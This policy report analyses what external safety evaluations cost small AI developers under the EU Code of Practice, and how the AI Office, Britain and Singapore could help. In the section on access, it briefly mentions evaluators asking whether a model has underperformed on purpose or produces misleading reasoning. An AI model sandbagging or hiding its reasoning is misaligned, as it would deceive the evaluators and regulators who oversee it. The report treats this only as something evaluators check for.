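*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) collects the costs of benchmarks in programming, web browsing, science and customer service. Running one agent once through the selected benchmarks costs a median of roughly $800 in model usage fees. On GAIA, a set of 165 questions that call for web research and other tools, the median run cost $140 and the most expensive cost $2,829. The most expensive runs on the seven benchmarks with published prices add up to $7,630. An evaluator who allowed 20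 attempts at every task would spend about $16,000 based on the median cost, or about $150,000 based on the most expensive runs.

Budgets based on the costs listed on a public leaderboard can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) compared one leaderboard's costs with standardised estimates for the same runs and reported differences of up to 11.7 times.

A small developer that stays well behind the leaders can expect the computing bill for an evaluation to shrink, but one that tries to catch up cannot. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that from April 2024 to November 2025, the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of five to ten a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of three to 18 a year. If a test costs €10,000 on a model today, then at the slowest of these rates it would cost €2,000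 next year on an equally capable model, but €30,000 on next year's best. The evidence is weaker for programming than for science questions and mathematics, and the data from the programming benchmark are also consistent with no fall in price.

METR suggests in its template that evaluators run an agent until its performance levels off, or until the computing costs as much as paying a skilled person to do the same task. For 50 hacking tasks that would each take an expert eight hours, at an assumed €100 an hour, the spending limit is €40,000.

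A developer testing its own model pays for chip time instead of another company's usage fees. At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, $50,000 buys 25,000 chip-hours, enough to run 37 chips continuously for four weeks. A small firm may have to divert those chips from serving customers or from its next training run.

### Human trials

A trial with volunteers can cost as much as all the evaluators together. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The materials were harmless substitutes. Half of the participants could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of the time. The trial ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in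 a biosafety laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts.

Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total. They received an hourly wage and a bonus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) puts the going rate for volunteers in online studies at $12 to $15 an hour. At $15, wages alone would have come to about $340,000, and people who travel to a laboratory five days a week may expect more. The laboratory, materials, supervisors and ethical review would add to that.

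The trial still did not settle its main question. Four of the 77 participants with language models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 and 19 percent, respectively. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A small developer would save most of the money by running the same trial with 20 people, but it would learn very little about whether its model was dangerous.

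Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, see more value in small trials. They asked ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people using ChatGPT finished the task, compared with one of the five using only the internet. They argue that such studies should record where people get stuck and how they use the model, rather than aim mainly for statistical proof. Such a record could help a developer design safeguards, but it would not do much to persuade a regulator that a model falls below a danger line. But they also conclude that laboratory trials take weeks to months and are not viable for every new release.

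Recruiting participants is a large job. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of one unreleased model, for which the organisers invited more than 7,000 people to take part in tests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Over 2,000 registered. The organisers checked each one by hand and ended up with 527 usable teams.

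Trials on a computer avoid the cost of a laboratory. A 2026 study by He, Shaaban and colleagues compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity tasks. Such a trial can show whether a model helps people plan an experiment or find a mistake in one, but not whether they can keep cells alive or use a pipette accurately.

A small developer can often do without a human trial, because METR's template treats it as one of several possible methods. In 2025 the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think decided, as a precaution, to treat their models as a possible biological weapons risk. In its template, METR presumes the same of any model with similar scores on biology benchmarks, unless other evidence, such as a laboratory trial, suggests otherwise. A developer that accepts this presumption saves the cost of the trial but has to pay for safeguards,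 including identity checks on some customers, filters on the model's answers and better protection against theft of the weights.

### Access and the developer's own staff

The developer must also prepare the model for outside evaluators. They may need the version with the fewest safeguards, which would be valuable to a criminal, so the developer needs a secure way to share it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies show the most sensitive material only on their own premises, to part of the evaluation team, under a strict confidentiality agreement. This protects trade secrets, but the developer's staff have to negotiate the agreement and host the visitors.

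Evaluators need developers to answer questions as well as provide access to the model. METR asks, for example, whether anyone has spent at least a week of full-time work drawing out the model's abilities on complex tasks, whether training could have made its written reasoning misleading, and whether the model has ever shown signs of underperforming on purpose. Under the template, several internal researchers check the answers for omissions. In a firm with 60 employees, those researchers may also be the people trying to finish the model.

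The time a developer's engineers spend on an evaluation does not appear on any invoice, but it can delay a release. If the model's software crashes during a test, the evaluators have to wait for the developer to fix it. A large company can assign a permanent team to this work.

### A budget for one release

The budget below is for a developer whose evaluations don't include a human trial. It assumes the developer provides one half-time engineer for each of the four evaluations and spends ten person-days building secure access, at an internal cost of €600 a day. The computing figure is also an assumption, within the range suggested by published benchmark costs.

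| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | 240 person-days at €1,500 | €360,000 |
| Computing | lump sum | €50,000 |
| Developer's engineers | 50 person-days at €600 | €30,000 |
| Total | | €440,000 |

Evaluators account for more than four-fifths of the total cost. The total excludes legal fees, travel and the salaries of a team waiting to release the model. A human trial as large as Hong and colleagues' would probably at least double it.

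The evaluators' fees of €360,000 a year are 1.8 percent of revenue for a developer earning €20 million annually and 0.0018 percent for one earning €20 billion. For a start-up with €2 million in sales they are 18 percent, and only investors could pay them. The share also depends on how many risks need outside testing and how often the developer releases a model. The next table shows the fees for a year, both in euros and as a share of €20 million in revenue.

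| Risk areas tested | One release | Two releases | Four releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | €90,000 (0.45%) | €180,000 (0.9%) | €360,000 (1.8%) |
| Two | €180,000 (0.9%) | €360,000 (1.8%) | €720,000 (3.6%) |
| Four | €360,000 (1.8%) | €720,000 (3.6%) | €1,440,000 (7.2%) |

A developer that tests everything four times a year pays 16 times as much as one that tests a single risk once. The exemption for similarly safe models can therefore save a small firm more than any discount on the daily rate. The second evaluation of a product line should be cheaper than the first, because the evaluators already have their tests and access.

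The useful life of a result is harder to predict. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as developers adjust the model or the software around it. They recommend a fresh review after each major release or serious incident, with automated monitoring in between. The table does not include the continuing cost of that monitoring.

Human trials go out of date too. During the eight-week trial by Hong and colleagues, two of the companies whose models they used released new ones, and participants were given access to them. The results appeared six months after the last session. The organisation that ran the trial planned another study of novices in 2026, according to *Active Site*, a page published by the research training programme MATS.

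### Ready-made tests and templates

Small developers can save the most by reducing the evaluators' time. If designing and adapting tests takes eight of an evaluator's 20 days, having suitable tests already available for all four risks would save the developer 96 person-days, or €144,000.

Researchers have published many such tests. METR's template lists two for cyber attacks, four for biology and chemistry, two studies of persuasion for harmful manipulation, and a longer series for loss of control, including tests of a model's ability to do AI research by itself. METR also warns that benchmark scores have no clear relationship to harm in the real world. In Hong and colleagues' trial, for example, language models that outperformed experts on biology benchmarks did not produce a significant improvement in the laboratory.

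A published test also loses value once its questions and answers enter training data. Some authors put a distinctive string of characters in their test files so that developers can filter the files out, but this works only if developers look for the string. Tests on weapons are harder to publish because the questions themselves may help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a set of about 1,000 questions on bacterial threats whose release depended on a review of that danger. A small developer may need to get permission to use the best tests or work with an evaluator who already has it.

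METR's template reduces the work of writing a safety policy, though it does not replace any of the testing. It is free of copyright restrictions and provides most of the wording, including the conditions for external evaluation and the list of what evaluators should receive. A firm without a policy team could adapt it much faster than it could write its own. But METR cautions that the draft may not fully comply with the Code and that its example safeguards may be inadequate. The section on harmful manipulation leaves the danger line blank for the developer to fill in.

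Commenters to NTIA proposed ways to make access less expensive. One was "structured transparency", in which auditors use a company's data to answer specific questions without obtaining all of it. Another was to build on the checks a company already carries out. Both reduce the work of preparing material for outsiders, but they also make the evaluator more dependent on what the developer has chosen to record, and a small firm may have recorded little.

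### Shared tests

Developers can share the cost of expensive work. The Frontier Model Forum, the Packard Foundation and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit concerned with pandemics, helped to pay for Hong and colleagues' trial, so no single developer had to bear the whole cost.

Participants in the shared trial could switch freely among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the results show the effect of having access to all of them, but not how dangerous any one was. A small developer whose model was not in the trial learns even less about its own product. The developer could argue that a weaker model is unlikely to help novices more than the leading ones did, but a model trained heavily on biology could be an exception.

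Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a way to apply the findings to other models. A group of organisations would pay for one or more large laboratory studies to find out exactly where a model helps people past an obstacle. They would then turn those moments into a benchmark, using text, images and sound from the laboratory, and run it on each new model. A small developer could run this benchmark for the price of computing. The benchmark would still depend on the original volunteers and equipment, and someone would have to check periodically that its scores still predicted what people can do.

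*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) presents a shared system for testing AI agents and reports 21,730 runs on it across nine models and nine benchmarks. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 each. The system cut evaluation time from weeks to hours and removed common programming errors. A small developer using it would not have to build its own, but would still need specialists to choose the tests and interpret the results.

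### Cheap screening first

METR recommends starting with automated tests and moving to more intensive ones if the results cause concern. It also allows less effort on elicitation for models substantially behind the leading ones. Suppose a screening takes ten person-days per risk and a full evaluation takes 60. If the screening clears two of four risks, the total falls from 240 person-days to 160. If it clears none, the total rises to 280. On these figures, screening saves time on average if it has more than a one-in-six chance of clearing a given risk.

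Under the Code, however, a reassuring score can excuse a developer from using an external evaluator only as part of the case that the model is similarly safe to an older one. Evaluators can still use screening to decide where to spend their 20 days.

Researchers have also found ways to make screening cheaper. Ndzomga tested agents only on tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents had solved. This reduced the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and kept the ranking of agents largely intact, but predictions of their actual scores became unreliable. A developer could use this method for a first check of whether its model is stronger than a reference model, but it would be a poor way to decide whether the model had passed a fixed danger threshold. The method also leaves out the hardest tasks, which are the most likely to reveal a new ability.

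*EarlyEval* (2026) describes another way to cut costs, which is to stop a run once its outcome seems predictable. One pass through a set of programming tasks with images cost over $2,200 for the most expensive model in its comparison. In a safety test, though, a late success still counts, and stopping a run that starts badly could hide it.

Neither method would reduce the total cost much, because the specialists who read the results cost far more than the computing. In the €440,000 budget, cutting the computing cost by 44 to 70 percent saves €22,000 to €35,000, or 5 to 8 percent of the total.

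### Open release

A developer that publishes its model's weights lets anyone test the model, and the testers cover their own labor and computing costs. Independent researchers may find problems that a hired team would miss in 20 days.

However, the developer cannot choose what these testers examine. A popular model may attract hundreds of them, while an obscure one from a small firm may attract none. Testers are also likely to prefer work they can do cheaply and publish freely, which favours jailbreaks over laboratory work on pathogens.

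Open release also comes too late to replace the evaluation that the Code requires beforehand, because the developer cannot recall the weights once they are published. METR's template therefore rules out publishing the weights of a model that reaches its danger threshold for chemical and biological weapons. A developer following the template has to pay for tests of whether its model has reached that threshold before it can let others test the model for free.

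## What the EU's AI Office could offer small developers

A small developer that has signed the Code and cannot afford an outside evaluation can ask the AI Office for help. Under the last sentence of Appendix 3.5, SMEs and small mid-caps "may contact the AI Office, which may provide support or resources". The Office does not have to agree, and there is no public sign that it has yet helped a firm in this way.

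### An offer without terms

Samwald and colleagues, who drafted the chapter, set no budget for this help, no criteria for choosing between applicants and no deadline for the Office to answer. They also did not say whether "resources" means money, computing time or staff. A firm has no right to the help and cannot appeal if the Office refuses.

Without a deadline for the Office to answer requests, a small firm could be hurt even if the Office is willing to help. If an answer took eight weeks, the firm would wait twice as long as it would for a four-week search for an evaluator. A firm that did not wait might release its model without an external evaluation and then learn that the Office would have paid for one.

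In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentioned no support scheme for small signatories. It described a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code. The Taskforce's meeting on 17 July 2026 covered monitoring models after release, clauses that let a developer go ahead when competitors release unsafe models, and copyright. CADE's summary of the meeting, *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), does not mention support for small firms. The Office may have helped some developers privately, but small developers cannot budget for unannounced help.

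There may have been no demand. The Commission's page lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Google, OpenAI and young European firms such as Pleias and Black Forest Labs. It also lists xAI, which signed only the Safety and Security chapter. But that chapter matters only to providers of models with systemic risk, and the Commission says there are few such providers. A small signatory without such a model has no external evaluation to pay for. If only two or three small firms a year ever need help, a scheme would be cheap to run, but officials would have little reason to set one up in advance.

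### Earlier drafts and the associations' requests

The second draft of the Code, from December 2024, included more definite help. It would have let small signatories rely on open-source evaluations, which anyone can download and run, and required large signatories to share tools and good practice with at least ten parties. If the large companies had shared good tests openly, small ones could have used them, and the large companies would have paid instead of the taxpayer.

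This plan had weaknesses. Public tests lose value once their questions enter training data. A small firm's model can be as dangerous as a large firm's, so it is hard to justify accepting weaker evidence about it just because the firm is small. Large developers might also have shared only the tools they no longer needed. The final chapter contains no measure of this kind, only Recital (e), in which signatories "recognise the advantages of collaborative efficiency", for example by sharing evaluation methods or infrastructure.

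Associations of small firms asked mostly for clarity and simpler paperwork. In its response to the consultation on the Code, ACT (2024), a trade association for small technology companies, recommended clearly defined proportionality measures for SMEs and templates for documentation, risk assessment and transparency. Templates would be cheap to supply and would save a firm without a policy team several weeks of writing. They would do little to reduce the €360,000 in evaluators' fees estimated earlier, because an evaluator would still have to test the model.

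### What the AI Act itself provides

The AI Act offers small companies a good deal of help, but most of it concerns AI systems rather than the models inside them. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product built around one, such as a program that sorts job applications. The Act classes some systems as high-risk because of their use. Before selling one, a provider must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. The EU's Omnibus of July 2026, a package of amendments that added small mid-caps to the Act, extended some of this help to them and reserved the rest for SMEs.

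| Article | Help for small firms | Applies to | Small mid-caps included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11(1) | Simplified technical documentation | High-risk systems | Yes, since 2026 |
| 17(2) | Quality management in proportion to size | High-risk systems | Yes, since 2026 |
| 56(5) | Reporting under codes of practice adjusted to size and capacity | General-purpose models | Yes, according to the Code |
| 57(3a) | Priority access to an EU sandbox | Some AI systems | Yes, since 2026 |
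| 58 | Free access to sandboxes | AI systems | No |
| 62 | Lower conformity-assessment fees | High-risk systems | No |
| 63(1) | Simplified quality management | High-risk systems | No |
| 99 | A lower ceiling on most fines | AI systems | Yes, since 2026 |

Article 56(5) is the only one of these provisions written for models. It says that reporting commitments and performance indicators under a code should reflect differences in size between participants, and the Omnibus left it unchanged. Samwald and colleagues cite it in their recital on smaller firms, which also covers small mid-caps. A developer could use Article 56(5) to argue for a shorter Model Report, but it is a weak basis for skipping a test.

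A sandbox is a supervised programme in which a firm develops and tests a product with a regulator's guidance before selling it. Member states must have at least one running by August 2027. The Omnibus allows the AI Office to open its own for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A start-up that makes both a language model and a chatbot could therefore apply to test the chatbot there, and it would learn about the model from some of the results. This is the closest the Act comes to offering model developers public help with testing. But the Office does not have to open a sandbox, and using one would not by itself satisfy Appendix 3.5, which calls for qualified outside evaluators.

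Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check compliance with the Act when the provider's documents are not enough to determine it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer cannot apply for such an evaluation and would probably not want one, since the findings can lead to a fine.

Little of the relief reaches model developers, as the rules on fines show. For most breaches of the rules on AI systems, the maximum fine for a small mid-cap is now the lower of a fixed sum and a percentage of turnover. A small mid-cap with €100 million in turnover can be fined up to 3 percent of turnover, or €3 million, if it neglects its duties for a high-risk system. It can be fined up to €15 million if it neglects its duties for a general-purpose model, because the Omnibus did not amend Article 101,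 which sets the maximum at the higher of 3 percent of turnover and €15 million.

ACT's *What European startups and SMEs should know as the AI Omnibus enters* (2026) says that the association's members had found the high-risk obligations disproportionate for small companies and that the amendments address several of their concerns. None of the amendments adds money or detail to the offer in Appendix 3.5. A new paragraph in Article 64 requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources, but only for enforcing the Act and subject to the normal budget procedure, so an official who wanted to pay for a start-up's evaluation would have to find the money elsewhere.

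### The Office's own evaluation contracts

The Commission has already bought outside expertise in testing models. In May 2025 it opened a tender worth about €9 million, according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025). The forum post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* gives the budgets of four of the six lots, which leaves about €2.3 million for the other two.

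| Lot | Budget | Contractors that have announced a role |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| Cyber attacks | €2 million | |
| Loss of control | €1.8 million | |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI (subcontractor) |
| Sociotechnical risks | about €2.3 million, shared with the next lot | Technopolis Group |
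| Software for testing AI agents | see above | |

FAR.AI is a non-profit that researches AI safety and attacks models to find their weaknesses. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors and says the work will last three years. SecureBio (2026), which specialises in biological threats, had already won a similar contract from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Governments are therefore drawing on some of the same few specialists a small developer would hope to hire. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code.

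The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, sets out similar tasks for each of the five risk lots. Contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and where to set the danger threshold. They then build new tests that stay private to the Commission, fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and reporting template. They also brief the Office on new developments and, on request, carry out more demanding work, such as attacks on a model's safeguards or trials with human volunteers.

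The €9.08 million budget pays for a limited amount of testing. At the €1,500 a day assumed earlier, it covers about 6,050 person-days. If every contract runs for three years, that is about 2,000 person-days a year, enough for 33 single-risk evaluations at 60 person-days each, or about 17 if half the money goes on workshops, software and briefings. The earlier estimate for the whole market was 120 evaluations a year. The lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks comes to €600,000 a year, or 400 person-days, spread over six organisations.

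The contracts are also meant for enforcement. The notice refers to Articles 89, 92 and 93, under which the Office monitors providers, evaluates models and orders corrections. Developers are subject to this testing and cannot use it as a service. To offer tests at a developer's request, the Commission would have to establish that the existing contracts can cover them or hold another tender. The tender for the existing contracts opened in May 2025, almost nine months before FAR.AI's announcement in February 2026.

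A smaller EU project might eventually add testing capacity. The European Commission has awarded the contract for its *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI*, which had a budget of €1.5 million. Under Article 84 of the AI Act, however, the Union's testing structures assist public authorities, so a small developer would benefit only if the Commission widened the structures' task.

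### Five ways to help

The Office could offer a small developer testing, money, computing time, a list of evaluators or a set of ready-made tests. The table below shows the estimated cost of each option, assuming that three small developers a year each release one model that needs external testing for all four named risks. The estimates use the earlier budget of €360,000 for evaluators' fees and €50,000 for computing per release.

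| Support | Public cost | Saving per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Tests by the Office's contractors | €1.08 million a year | €360,000 |
| Vouchers for half the evaluators' fees | €540,000 a year | €180,000 |
| Free computing time | €150,000 a year | €50,000 |
| List of recognised evaluators | about €60,000 a year | Time spent searching |
| Shared test suites | about €1.9 million to build | €144,000 |

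**Tests by the Office or its contractors** would help a firm most. The developer would not have to find an evaluator or judge its competence. The contractor would also easily meet the Code's definition of independence, because the developer would pay it nothing. A small firm might have to wait, though, because the Office would probably put enforcement first if a large company released a worrying model in the same month. Developers could also overuse a free service by submitting every trial version, but a limit of one evaluation for each major release would prevent most of that.

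The Commission's private tests are useful for enforcement because developers have not seen the questions. If a contractor ran them on a small developer's servers, the developer could record them. The Code forbids this without the evaluator's permission, but a breach would be hard to detect. The Office would therefore need separate tests for helping small developers, which would cost more than the table allows for.

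**Vouchers** would let a developer choose its own evaluator while the Office paid part of the bill. Once the rules were in place, officials could approve a request in days, because they would check only the developer's size, the evaluator's qualifications and the price. But a developer could still choose an evaluator known for leniency, partly at public expense.

Because evaluators are scarce, they could also absorb some of the subsidy by raising their prices. If the daily rate rose from €1,500 to €1,800, the 240 person-days would cost €432,000, and with a half-price voucher the public and the developer would each pay €216,000. The developer would save €144,000 on the original price of €360,000. The other €72,000 of public money, a third of the subsidy, would go to the evaluator as a higher fee for the same work. The Office could cap the rate it subsidises, but if the cap were too low, evaluators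 would return to their larger clients.

**Computing time** is the easiest support to provide, because the EU already owns supercomputers and gives start-ups free time on some of them. It is also worth the least, covering about a ninth of the €440,000 budget. The developer would have to copy an unreleased model to a shared machine, and securing that machine may take longer than running the tests. The developer could also easily use the free hours to train its next model, which can be hard for outsiders to distinguish from testing. Giving the hours to the evaluator instead would remove most of the temptation to misuse them.

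**A list of recognised evaluators** would cost little more than officials' time. The figure in the table is based on officials examining 20 candidates a year and spending five days on each, at €600 a day. The drafters planned such a list in the second draft but dropped it from the final version. A small firm could immediately use the list to contact every recognised specialist in its field. The list would not make evaluators more independent, because the developer would still pay them. An overcautious Office might also recognise so few evaluators that they could charge high prices.

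The Office could also require listed evaluators to report their fees, so that it would know the normal price of an evaluation when a firm claimed it could not afford one.

**Shared test suites** save evaluators from designing tests from scratch. The UK's AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, paid £400,000 (roughly €470,000) for a suite of automated benchmarks covering the chemical and biological abilities of language models. If ready-made tests save eight days for each of three evaluators, as assumed earlier, such a suite saves €36,000 per evaluation and pays for itself after 13 evaluations. That would take more than four years if only three small developers used it, and the suite would be out of date by then. If all providers used it, at 30 evaluations of each risk a year, it would take about five months. Suites are therefore worth funding for the whole industry, but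 not for small firms alone.

A developer that runs a shared test suite itself has not had an external evaluation. It could also train its model on the questions, deliberately or by accident. The Office could reduce this risk by publishing some of the questions for practice and giving the rest only to evaluators.

Combining a list with vouchers that firms can spend only on listed evaluators would probably be the best value. The list would keep public money away from unqualified evaluators, and the vouchers would give new evaluators a reason to apply for recognition. For the three developers in the example, the two together would cost about €600,000 a year, roughly a fifth of the Commission's annual spending on its evaluation contracts. In the meantime, the Office could publish what it is already paying contractors to produce: the testing procedure, the reporting template and perhaps the software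 for testing agents. This need not reveal any private test questions, and the template would partly meet ACT's request.

### Helping a firm and enforcing against it

All of this help would come from the firm's regulator. For companies that sign the Code, the European Commission focuses on whether they follow it, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. A developer that asks for help with Appendix 3.5 is therefore telling its regulator that it may be unable to meet a commitment the regulator checks.

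A start-up might accept a free test six weeks before release and learn from the contractor that its model can break into company networks without human help. The start-up would want to add a safeguard and test again, but the Office would already know the result and might feel bound to open an inquiry. Another firm that heard about the case might run a weaker test itself instead of asking for help.

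This risk to developers is easy to exaggerate. A signatory has to describe its evaluations in the Model Report, so the Office would normally learn of serious findings by the day of release. Accepting help mainly means that the Office learns of them earlier. If a model is dangerous, earlier notice benefits everyone else, though perhaps not the developer.

The risk to enforcement seems more serious. If the Office tests a model, raises no objection and then learns that the model has helped criminals, finding against the developer would also mean admitting that its own test had failed. Officials might prefer to treat the case as bad luck. The developer would argue that it had relied on the Office's judgement. Larger competitors that paid for their own evaluations could complain that the Office went easier on the firms it had helped.

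Contractors face the same conflict. An organisation that tested a start-up's model last year should not decide this year, on the Commission's behalf, whether that testing was adequate. But if the Commission required all its contractors to turn down private clients, small developers would lose some of the best evaluators. A narrower rule would let contractors work for developers but bar them from any enforcement case about a model they had tested.

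The simplest way to separate the roles inside the Office is to give them to different people. A support team would arrange evaluations, and an enforcement team would see the results only in the Model Report. This rule would need an exception for findings that point to an immediate danger. The split would cost little, but a developer would have to trust colleagues in one small organisation not to share results with each other. Confidentiality rules would not guarantee this, since they mainly stop officials from revealing business secrets to outsiders.

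National authorities could provide the help instead. Article 70(8) already allows them to advise SMEs and small mid-caps on the Act, and they cannot fine a provider for breaching its duties on general-purpose models. A start-up in Paris could therefore speak more freely to a French authority than to the AI Office. But few national authorities are likely to have specialists in biological weapons or loss of control, and building that expertise in all 27 member states would be wasteful. It would be more sensible for them to hand out vouchers, which requires no knowledge of how to test a model.

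The Omnibus contains a partial precedent for high-risk systems under the AI Office's supervision. Where the Act requires a third-party conformity assessment of such a system, the Commission must entrust it to a notified body, an organisation officially designated for such checks. Officials therefore do not have to defend a test they ran themselves. The provider pays the notified body directly, and the Commission can withdraw the task if the body performs it badly. But the body acts on the Commission's behalf, so it is not a confidential adviser to the provider, and a small provider still has to find the money.

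Article 57(12) of the AI Act protects firms in regulatory sandboxes from administrative fines for infringements if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, although they remain liable for damage to others. A similar rule for assisted evaluations would make developers more willing to ask for help, and the Office could still order them to fix or withdraw a dangerous model. The protection would have to end if the developer had concealed information or changed the model after the test. Lawmakers would probably have to amend the Act to create this protection, since the sandbox rules cover AI systems and the fines for model providers come from Article 101.

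Vouchers avoid most of these difficulties without new legislation. The Office would check that the firm was small enough and the evaluator good enough, pay its share, and see the findings when it received the Model Report. It would not have to defend a test of its own, but it would share the blame for a poor evaluation because it had approved the evaluator.

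## Public money for an evaluation market in Britain and Singapore

Vouchers and free tests help a small developer only if there are competent evaluators to do the work. Britain and Singapore have spent public money to create more of them, although neither has a general rule that AI developers must hire one. Both governments fund "AI assurance", a broad trade that includes checking hiring software for bias and customer-service chatbots for wrong answers. Testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, which the EU's Code requires, is a small part of it.

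### The size of the British market

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published Britain's plan, the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, in September 2025. DSIT counts at least 524 companies in the British AI assurance market. In 2024 they contributed about £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of their output minus the goods and services used to produce it. The sector employs an estimated 12,500 people, or about 24 per company.

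The government projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removes the barriers to wider use of AI. That would require growth of about 30 percent a year for 11 years. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, Sue Daley of techUK, a trade association working with the government, speaks of a smaller possible increase, six-fold over the next decade, which would mean about £6 billion.

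The government's figures come from an economic analysis by DSIT, but the roadmap does not explain the method. It also cites 161 UK-based assurance firms, from DSIT's November 2024 study, without explaining why this differs from the count of 524. The larger count may include foreign companies and firms for which assurance is a sideline.

Companies that build or use AI do much of the assurance themselves. Third-party firms, which check other companies' systems, make up "a relatively small portion" of the market, and the government does not say how small. Only some of those firms test models, and even fewer employ people who could judge whether a model helps with a biological weapon. A developer looking for an evaluator under the Code therefore has far fewer than 524 companies to choose from.

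### Four barriers

The government blames four problems for holding the industry back, and proposed a remedy for each.

| Barrier | Remedy proposed in 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain quality | Code of ethics, then professional certification | Code in preparation |
| Shortage of skills | Framework of skills and competencies | In preparation |
| Poor access to information | Map of what evaluators need, then guidelines | Map in preparation |
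| Too little innovation | £11 million fund | Research centre set up, no grants to evaluators announced |

Customers can't easily tell a good assurance firm from a bad one, because technical standards are still in development and no body accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issues a certificate of competence in AI assurance. The government also cites a World Privacy Forum report that up to 38 percent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm.

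Assurance firms, especially smaller ones, struggle to hire and keep people who understand machine learning, law and technical standards. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that firms train auditors themselves because outside courses are expensive and of little practical use. A small evaluator that pays for this training may lose the employee to a larger competitor.

Clients often don't provide information, either to protect trade secrets or because they never recorded it. They can also create a security risk by handing over more than the evaluator needs. DSIT wants to map what each kind of assurance requires, from a few documents to full access to a model's inner workings. Before signing a contract, a developer with 60 employees could use such a map to see what it would have to prepare. The government also mentions a pilot of secure enclaves by the AI Security Institute, the developer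 Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software. These enclaves are protected computing environments in which an evaluator can test a model without either side exposing its secrets to the other.

The government says that the market offers little incentive to invest in new assurance methods, and that developers and evaluators have few places to do research together.

### Certifying people before firms

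DSIT considered three ways of showing customers which evaluators are competent: certifying the people who do the work, certifying the procedures they use, and accrediting their firms. It decided to start by certifying people.

Certified procedures would make different firms' work more consistent, but certification is slow and expensive. The government points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products, where approval takes an average of six months to a year and the cost has driven many firms away. Assurance firms also adapt their work to each client, and certification could lock in a method before experts agree it is the right one.

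An accreditation scheme for evaluation firms would need general criteria that cover very different kinds of work, and there are few standards to base those criteria on. UKAS is running a pilot for bodies that certify AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, but a company with an excellent management system can still have a dangerous model.

A qualification for individuals should go out of date more slowly, since knowledge of statistics or computer security remains useful when the tests change. DSIT cites the example of the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets professional standards for a field that also developed without them. The government concedes that a profession needs courses and qualifications that hardly exist yet, and it thinks it is too early for a regulated professional body.

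This choice will not help small model developers much at first. The government suggests beginning with AI auditors because auditing is the most mature part of the trade. Specialists in biological or cyber risks would therefore have to wait. An employee's certificate also does not prove that the firm has the information security and independence the Code requires.

### What the money has bought so far

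DSIT launched the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. BCS, the professional body for IT, leads it for an initial one-year term, and its members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. The consortium is responsible for the code of ethics, the skills framework and the map of information needs. All three were still in preparation in September 2026, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026).

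The AI Assurance Innovation Fund is also behind schedule. DSIT had promised to open the first round in spring 2026, but in September techUK was still planning a discussion of what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications". The OECD's entry on the scheme, *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026), was last updated in July and lists no awards.

The clearest result so far is a research centre. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, records a payment of £10.5 million before VAT to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's national institute for measurement science. The contract runs from April 2026 to March 2030, and DSIT awarded it without a competition, saying there was no reasonable alternative supplier. The centre will study how to measure the performance of AI systems, especially highly capable ones, and NPL says the centre will help start-ups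 develop and pilot assurance tools.

ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* describes the centre as part of the £11 million fund. If the whole contract came out of that fund, only £500,000 would remain for other recipients, and with VAT the contract would exceed the fund. The contract notice does not mention the fund, so the centre may also have other money.

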